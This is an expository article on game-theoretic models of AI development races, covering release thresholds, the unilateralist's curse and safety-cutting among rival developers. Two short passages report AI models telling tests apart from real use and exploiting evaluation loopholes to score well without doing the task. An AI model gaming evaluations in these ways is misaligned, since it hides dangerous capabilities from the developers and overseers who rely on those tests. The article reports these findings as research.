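# The First-Mover Dilemma in AI Development: Why the Most Risk-Tolerant Developer Sets the Pace, and How to Model It

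## Why AI development is described as a race

The first-mover dilemma in AI development is that developers may all move faster than any of them would like because each fears being the only one to slow down. A developer is any company or state that builds frontier AI, and the frontier is the capability level of the most advanced system at a given time. Each developer may prefer that everyone go slowly enough to make the systems safe, but one that slows down alone could lose customers, influence or, if it is a state, military standing to its rivals. Economists and philosophers study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

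The heads of two AI companies described the dilemma at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination, and "that is hard". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected human-level AI sooner than Hassabis did, wished for the five to ten years that Hassabis's forecast allowed. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Asked on another panel that week whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis replied, "I think so," according to *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* in the AI policy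 newsletter Transformer.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, begin their analysis of two competing firms with these remarks and ask why coordination is hard. They and Transformer credit Amodei with the comment that a slowdown "would be better for the world", but the transcripts of Digital Watch and the World Economic Forum attribute it to Hassabis. When Amodei spoke of enforcement, he had other countries in mind. He said he was very confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if the competition were only between the two of them. Hassabis sounded less sure about the companies in June, when he spoke at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories.

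### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful developer gets 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

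Racing earns each side a payoff one point higher whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival takes care and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual care. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the same game in *Against racing to AGI* with a payoff of 2 for mutual racing, and stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

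The assurance game changes a single number. Racing alone now gives 2 instead of 4.

| Assurance game | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer that expects its rival to be careful now does best to be careful too, because it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by racing. Mutual care is therefore now a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is still one too, because a developer that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each developer believes about the other. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from care and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, from racing, so care is better when q is greater than one half.

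The remedy depends on which of these games developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty on racing of more than one point. In the assurance game, the payoffs already favor restraint, but developers lack confidence that the other side will hold back. Inspections or visible commitments could provide that confidence.

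The danger of racing can turn the first game into the second. Suppose a lone racer gets 4 if nothing goes wrong, but racing causes a disaster with probability d, which leaves the racer with nothing. Its expected payoff is then 4(1 − d), which drops below 3 once d exceeds 25% and is 2, the figure in the second table, when d is 50%. The payoff from mutual racing shrinks too, but it stays above the 0 that a lone careful developer gets, so a developer that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division in a much richer model. When risk is low relative to profits, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival, and when risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

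Transformer called the situation at Davos a prisoner's dilemma, but the remarks fit either game. In both tables, a company prefers everyone slowing down (3) to everyone racing (1). To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would pause or pull ahead if all its rivals had already paused.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, misjudge the payoffs. The case for racing needs the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, but they think it understates the catastrophic risk that racing adds and overstates what the winner gains. They also object to treating the rival's choice as given, since one country's racing makes the other's more likely. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to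 race, which also follows from the second table. The disagreement is therefore largely about how certain the rival is to race, and whether deterrence or offers of cooperation can change that.

### What a race model contains

Fuller models make explicit several things that the 2×2 games reduce to four pairs of numbers, starting with the players. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximizing firms, though they suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one of which has a capability lead, Δ. If both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. This probability is 50% with no lead and about 73% with a lead equal to σ.

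In a race for a prize, the first-mover advantage is what a developer gains by arriving first rather than second, and the second-mover share, S, is the part of the prize that goes to whoever arrives second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* values a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so S equals 1 − W. The smaller S is, the stronger the incentive to preempt, meaning to act earlier than one would like in order to act before a rival.

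Researchers dispute how small S is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "race" for a contest with a finish line, and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. Their finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to allow world domination. Without such an advantage, the losers can catch up, and losing is much less frightening. In 2025 they doubted that a race to AGI had begun, although official documents already used the language of racing. In 2024, a US congressional commission had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. Many formal models have no finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

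The prize would do little harm if faster development did not reduce safety. In Gan's model, the trade-off arises because a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability and 5% to safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a safety threshold instead rises at a fixed rate, and each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one. A firm races if it develops at full speed and paces if it develops only as fast as safety advances. Two firms that pace exactly along the threshold run no risk in this model. The term "pacing" echoes Amodei's call in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier".

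Finally, it matters who suffers from a disaster. If a failure ruins only the developer that caused it, a careful rival can wait for the reckless one to fail and then take over the market. Waiting offers no such protection if the disaster harms every developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) emphasizes that the second mover is harmed by the first mover's failure even if it holds back.

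Models that run over time represent the danger with a hazard rate, the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If H is the sum of the hazard over a period, the probability of at least one disaster in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly less than 12% because a disaster in March removes the chance of a first disaster in April.

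The effect of a pause depends on where the hazard comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, developing new technology creates the danger, so stopping development ends it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the frontier is above the safety threshold, so a system that is already too advanced stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Gan includes both kinds of hazard, one for each month a system is in use and one for each step of training a stronger system.

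Gan also separates two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. They are competing for a prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. In his calibrated scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. The inputs are assumptions and illustrative judgments, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real laboratories. Separating the two causes is still useful, because a remedy for one can leave the other in place.

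### Tolerance, estimate and stakes

When a developer releases a system that others consider too dangerous, commentators tend to call it risk-taking. The word covers three different things, and a small calculation helps to keep them apart. Let coming first without a disaster be worth 100, coming second be worth 100S, and a disaster cost the developer L. Leave aside the chance that the rival's system fails. A developer that believes the probability of disaster to be p gains by releasing if

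(1 − p) × 100 − p × L > 100S, which is the same as p < (100 − 100S) / (100 + L).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the developer's risk tolerance, the highest probability of disaster at which it would still release. The p on the left is its risk estimate, the probability it assigns to disaster. Four invented developers show how the estimate and the tolerance combine.

| Developer | S | L | Risk tolerance | Risk estimate | Releases? |
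|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 100 | 20% | 30% | No |
| Minds disaster less | 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| Believes the risk is lower | 0.6 | 100 | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| Has more to lose from coming second | 0.2 | 100 | 40% | 30% | Yes |

The last three developers look alike from the outside. The optimist is no more willing to take risks than the cautious developer and might change course after a worrying test result. The developer that dreads second place agrees with the cautious one about the danger and would mind a disaster just as much. Its risk tolerance is high only because of the race, and would fall if the runner-up were sure of a larger share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this last case when it warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

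### Where the models come from

Economists had most of the tools for modeling races before anyone applied them to AI. Around 1980, Glenn Loury modeled firms competing to develop a new technology, as did Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. In these models, which relate market structure to the speed of research, each firm makes a single investment decision. Later models let firms watch one another's progress, so a firm that fell behind could overtake the leader or give up. In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied preemption in games of timing. The loser of such a race misses out on the prize, but the winner's technology does not threaten to destroy both firms.

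Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included the threat of a common disaster in the first formal model of an AI race, which they circulated in 2013. In their model, each developer decides only once how much safety to give up, so none can respond if a rival slows down. Much of the literature in the following years contained no formal models. Economics papers returned to the older modelling tools in 2025 and 2026. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* combines preemption with a common disaster. Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to observe each other and stop or, in their second paper, to pause and resume.

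These newer models are clear partly because they treat the competitors as alike. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the firms have the same payoff function and face the same known hazard, and Gan's laboratories are also identical. *Racing to Ruin* cites one 2024 study by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo in which AI firms differ in risk aversion, but that study leaves out competition between them.

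## Why the least cautious developer decides when a system is released

Developers differ in how much danger they see in a new system and how much they accept, so they are ready to release at different times. When each can release alone, the first to be ready sets the date, and the others can only hold back their own systems.

### A threshold model of release

A small model makes the claim precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature. Suppose that several developers have built the same system. Releasing it immediately would cause a disaster with probability p0, but safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate k, so after t years the risk is

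p(t) = p0 × e^(−kt).

Every developer knows this, and developer i releases once the risk has fallen to its risk tolerance, r_i. Setting p(t) equal to r_i and solving for t gives its release date:

t_i = ln(p0 / r_i) / k.

Let the initial risk be 20% and let k be 0.5 a year, which means that the risk falls by about 39% each year.

| Developer | Risk tolerance | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6.0 years |
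| B | 2% | 4.6 years |
| C | 5% | 2.8 years |

C has the highest risk tolerance, 5%, so it releases first, after 2.8 years. A single developer with the three developers' average tolerance, 2.7%, would wait 4.0 years, but the average does not determine the release date. A and B could become ten times as cautious without delaying the first release. If C accepted a risk of only 2%, the first release would come 1.8 years later.

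Faster safety research leads C to release the system sooner but at the same risk, because C releases as soon as the risk falls to 5%. If k doubles, C releases after 1.4 years instead of 2.8. A developer that used some of the progress to raise its standards would wait longer than C and release at a lower risk.

The later releases add danger too. If A and B keep to their dates and the three risks are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 7.8%, and most of it comes from C. But A and B may well release earlier than planned, since careful developers may cut their safety work when a rival is about to release.

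A developer can also release first because it underestimates the risk. Suppose that B still accepts only a 2% risk but believes the risk is a quarter of its true size. It then releases after 1.8 years, a year before C, when it estimates the risk at 2% but the true risk is 8%. The developer with the highest ratio of risk tolerance to estimated risk releases first, so a developer with strict standards that underestimates the risk can be more dangerous than one with looser standards that estimates it accurately.

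### How the number of developers matters

Now suppose nobody knows the tolerances in advance, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10%, independently of the others. The highest of n tolerances is below x only if all n are, which has probability (x/10%)^n. The expected highest tolerance is therefore 10% × n/(n + 1). With the same p0 and k as before, the expected date of the first release is about 1.4 + 2/n years.

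| Developers | Expected highest tolerance | Expected first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 8.3% | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.6 years |

Every developer in the table is equally likely to have a high tolerance for risk, so a larger group is more likely to include at least one who does. Adding a second developer brings the expected release forward by a year, while adding a tenth brings it forward by about eight days.

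The effect levels off because no developer in this example accepts a risk above 10%. If tolerances follow an exponential distribution with the same 5% average, so that a few developers accept far more risk than the rest, the expected highest tolerance is 11.4% for five developers and 14.6% for ten. The harm from another entrant therefore depends on how much risk the rare reckless developer would accept, which is hard to infer from the average.

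### The unilateralist's curse

The same thing can happen among equally cautious actors with no selfish motive. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone. Each member wants to take it only if it serves the common good, and has to estimate whether it does. In their geoengineering example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulfates into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and cools the planet anyway.

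They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the value of the item. In their model, the step has a true value V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, a single actor refrains from a harmful step with probability F(−V*). All N actors refrain with that probability raised to the power N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

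P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If a release has a true value of −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is as large as a typical error.

| Actors able to release | Probability that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

No individual in this model is biased, since the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone releases the system, tends to rise further above the true value. Among five actors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.16 standard deviations on average, which is enough to make a release worth −1 look slightly beneficial.

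The curse is weaker when the harm is large relative to the actors' errors in estimating it. With five actors, a release worth −2 goes ahead 11% of the time, and one worth −3 less than 1% of the time. If the errors are twice as large, the release worth −2 goes ahead 58% of the time. The curse is therefore a particular problem for technologies whose dangers are hard to measure.

One of the paper's historical cases is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that uranium fission could lead to a bomb. He at first decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case is more complicated than the model because his estimate of the benefit depended on what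 he thought a rival was doing, a complication AI developers also face.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should lower their willingness to act alone to the level at which the group would act as often as it should if everyone followed the principle. They describe several ways to do this, and the example of five actors and a release worth −1 shows how much each could help.

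The most direct remedy is to share data and reasoning. If the five pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would go ahead with the harmful release only 1% of the time. But communication can take a lot of time and effort, the information itself may be dangerous, and people who have heard the same arguments often still disagree.

Actors who cannot talk to each other can each correct their own estimate by asking what the release would be worth if that estimate were the highest in the group. They assume this because an actor's choice changes the outcome only when everyone else holds back. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the calculation. If true values vary around zero with the same spread as the errors, each of two actors should go ahead only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds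 1. Four actors who follow this rule would carry out the harmful release 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still carry out a beneficial one, worth +1, 94% of the time. The rule is hard to apply because each actor must know roughly how many others there are and how large the errors tend to be.

Finally, actors can keep their own opinions and leave the decision to the group. A majority vote among the five would approve the harmful release 3% of the time. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide would approve it 16% of the time, which is still less often than when any member can release alone, because the outcome would depend on one estimate instead of the highest of five. If a vote is impossible, each actor can act only if it expects that a majority would be in favor. Groups can also rely on existing laws or customs, or create them where there are none. In 1974, American microbiologists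 agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

The best-known objection concerns history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes up Bostrom and colleagues' concession that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. History is also a weaker guide when a single failure could be worse than all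 earlier failures combined, because the gains from past successes do not show that such a risk is worth taking.

Other critics think that people already correct for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in any group of actors, even one whose members allow for their own fallibility. The calculation with thresholds supports this objection, but it also shows how much actors must know to escape the curse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may conform by instinct about as much as the principle would require. This instinct is hard to rely on among competitors, who may conform by following the developer that releases.

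Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often solve the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who overrate their ideas. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most when harms are rare but extreme, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and he thought future AI would combine all three.

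A vote among only those able to take a step may also be biased toward approval. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may be unable to take the step precisely because they judged it harmful and stopped working toward it. For example, a laboratory that decided years ago not to build frontier AI systems would have no vote, so all the voters would be people who had thought the work worth doing.

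For AI developers, the largest gap in the remedy may be that it assumes good will. The principle helps an actor that wants the common good correct an honest mistake, but it gives no reason to hold back to a developer that knows the release is harmful on balance and expects to profit anyway. Incomplete adoption is also a problem. If four of the five actors leave the decision to the group and the fifth does not, the probability of the harmful release is still at least 16%, and it is much higher if the fifth is also the most optimistic.

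### Where the claim breaks down

In both models, every developer can release at any time, but in practice a reckless developer cannot release a system it has not yet built. It releases only once it has the capability and the risk has fallen to a level it tolerates. In the threshold model, if C needs four years to build the system, it still releases first, but the risk has dropped to 2.7% by then. If C needs five years, B releases before it, and C's tolerance no longer affects the date of the first release. A cautious leader can therefore control the release date for as long as its capability lead lasts.

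It also matters whether anyone can undo a release. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster over a year of use, spread evenly, and the developer withdraws it after a month. The risk falls to about 0.4%. Withdrawal is practical for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model, which users can download and keep. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even reversible steps can cause damage before anyone notices it, and can lead to wasteful struggles between actors who keep undoing each other's work.

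If a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, a high tolerance for risk is mainly that developer's own problem. A developer that accepts a 5% risk of ruin with each release has a 60% chance of surviving ten releases, compared with 90% for one that accepts 1%. Over time, the industry would lose its most reckless developers. A disaster that harms all developers prevents this selection because it harms the cautious ones too.

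The calculations for the curse assume that actors make their mistakes independently. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability that at least one of five actors carries out the harmful release falls from 58% to 41%. With perfect correlation it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor. But shared errors also make voting less useful. With perfect correlation, a majority would approve the harmful release 16% of the time, compared with 3% if errors were independent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If widely used tests had this weakness, they would mislead many developers in the same direction.

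Finally, others may be able to block a release. If a release needed a majority of the three developers in the threshold model, B's tolerance would determine the timing, and the release would come after 4.6 years. If each developer had a veto, the timing would depend on A's tolerance, and the release would come after 6.0 years. But vetoes can also block good releases, because the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome. With five veto holders, a beneficial release, worth +1, would go ahead only 42% of the time.

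A government can override a developer's choice of release date. The United States blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds by June 12, 2026, and lifted the ban on June 30, according to an AFP story on NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request before the public launch on July 9. Both delays were short, however, and both companies were American. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national law can recreate the problem among countries, since the government most in favor of a step is the most likely to permit it.

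### How much developers differ in caution

How much this matters depends on how widely developers differ in risk tolerance, but the available evidence covers their practices better than their tolerances. The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. An A corresponds to 4.0 and an F to 0.

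| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

In the index, Anthropic and Mistral are more than two full grades apart. On existential safety, the area closest to the disasters in the models, even the best companies got only a D+. The reviewers therefore consider none of the developers careful enough, and some much worse than the rest. If the companies at the bottom are also behind in capability, their low standards will affect release dates later than the threshold model implies.

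A low grade does not prove a high risk tolerance. One of the six graded areas is information sharing, so a company can lose points for disclosing little. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV. The reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. The reviewers' comments on individual companies are sometimes more informative than the grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, which suggests that they estimate the risk to be low. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could reflect either a low risk estimate or a high risk tolerance.

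Tests of the models rank the companies differently. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Yet two other Google models were better than any rival at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. These results measure how models behave and give little indication of how dangerous a model would have to be for a company to hold it back.

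Applying the threshold model requires knowing each developer's risk tolerance and its own estimate of the risk of a given release, but these numbers are largely missing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, and would be the natural place to state a maximum acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute finds that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and its reviewers urge Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Company leaders' remarks about the overall danger of AI cannot replace the missing numbers, because they concern the whole technology rather than a particular release.

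There is better evidence that informed people disagree about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, and the rest thought it less likely. The survey did not cover particular releases, but if developers' estimates vary nearly as much as researchers' do, the curse could operate even among companies with identical standards.

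A developer's tolerance may not be fixed either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments have not yet replaced. In the threshold model, A and B stay as cautious as they were while C prepares to release, but the changed pledges suggest that real companies might become less cautious in that situation.

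## How rivals push each other to cut safety

The threshold model treats each developer's caution as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) instead lets developers choose their safety levels in response to each other. All the developers in this model have the same goals and the same attitude to their rivals, so none of the danger comes from one developer being unusually reckless.

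### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

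A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose most of its market by coming second has a high e even if it feels no hostility toward its rivals, because 1 − e corresponds to the second-mover share S. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

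Suppose A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.6. If both take full precautions, A wins by 0.2. If B lowers its safety level to 0.7, its score rises by 0.3 and it wins, but with a 30% risk of disaster. A can then regain the lead by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.9.

The value of μ determines how much of a gap in capability a team can make up for by cutting safety. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which makes up for the largest possible gap if μ is 1, but only half of it if μ is 2.

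### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the situation in AI research, where organizations know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

Take two teams with the same safety level s, and suppose that one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its probability of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its system is now less safe by ε, so the expected cost is ε/2. In equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

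es/μ = 1/2, which gives s = μ/(2e), or 1 if μ/(2e) is greater than 1.

With e = 1 and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point through a series of small cuts. Suppose, with the same numbers, that both teams start at full safety and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's current level. The first team cuts to 0.82, the second cuts to 0.70, and the next two cuts are to 0.62 and 0.57. Their safety levels continue toward 0.5, where neither team gains from another cut. Each cut benefits the team that makes it, but both teams end up with the same 50% chance of winning as at the start, and each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

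### When teams know their capabilities

Now suppose that each of the two teams knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. The equilibrium safety level is

s(x) = x/(1 + e), or 1 if that is greater than 1.

A team with capability x is more capable than its rival with probability x/μ, so cutting safety by a small amount ε carries an expected loss of ε × x/μ. If the rival follows the formula s = x/(1 + e), its score rises by e/(1 + e) for each unit of capability. The cut therefore lets the team beat rivals that are up to ε(1 + e)/e more capable than itself. Each of those wins is worth es, so the expected gain is ε(1 + e)s/μ, which equals the expected loss when s = x/(1 + e). Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they seldom win, and a team's lack of precautions does damage only if it wins.

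If both teams know both capabilities, what matters is the leader's capability lead, Δ. The rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Winning is then worth less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is the lower of Δ/e and 1. When e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and two tied teams take no precautions.

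The probability of disaster in each case is an average over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Enmity e | μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity or doubling μ eliminates the risk when nobody knows anything, but a substantial risk remains when the teams have information.

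### Why information and extra teams often raise the risk

A team that does not know its capability has to allow for the possibility that it is the favorite and would win without cutting safety. Once it learns that it is weak, it has less to lose. Learning that it is strong does not make a team more careful in this model. A team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level of at most μ/(1 + e), while a team that knows nothing chooses μ/(2e). Since e is never above 1, 1 + e is never smaller than 2e, so even the strongest possible team is no more careful than it would have been if it had not known its capability.

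Learning the rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak winner, which requires every team to be weak, whereas when they know everyone's, it comes from a close race. As μ grows, the chance that two teams are within a given distance of each other falls roughly as 1/μ, but the chance that both are below a given capability falls as 1/μ². Full information is therefore the riskiest case in the last row of the table. In the middle row, it is safer than private information because enmity is low and a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions.

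Armstrong and colleagues call the result an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm. They suggest that teams should share more when capabilities and enmity are low and keep more secret when either is high. But they warn that secrecy can undermine the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

Safety also depends on the number of teams. With n teams and no information, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en). A small cut in safety brings a team the same gain as before, but the added risk matters to it only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. When capabilities are public, the best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risks are as follows.

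| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own or all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Unlike in the threshold model, a newcomer adds danger here even if it is certain to be no more reckless than the others, because it makes all of them less careful.

The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom beats several rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. If the teams knew each other's capabilities, the same increase in teams would raise the risk from 10% to 22%.

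### Rivals that differ in enmity

All the teams in the paper share one value of e, although Armstrong and colleagues mention different values as a possible refinement. Such differences matter for whether the least cautious developer sets the pace. The following extension of the public-capabilities case is not from the literature.

Let rival j be Δj behind the leader and have enmity ej. The rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δj, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − ej)s to it. By the same steps as before, the leader is secure against rival j only if s ≤ Δj/ej. The leader must be secure against every rival, so its safety level is the smallest value of Δj/ej, or 1 if all the values are greater than 1.

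The same condition can be expressed as a risk tolerance. Rival j would rather win than let the leader win as long as its own system's probability of causing a disaster is below 1 − (1 − ej)s. If the leader takes full precautions, this tolerance equals ej. A rival with an enmity of 0.5 would then accept a risk of up to 50% to win, and one with an enmity of 1 would accept almost any risk.

Suppose that the leader has two rivals, one nearby and moderately hostile, the other far behind and as hostile as the model allows.

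| Situation | Near rival: Δ, e, Δ/e | Hostile rival: Δ, e, Δ/e | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rival far behind | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Hostile rival catches up | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 1, 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

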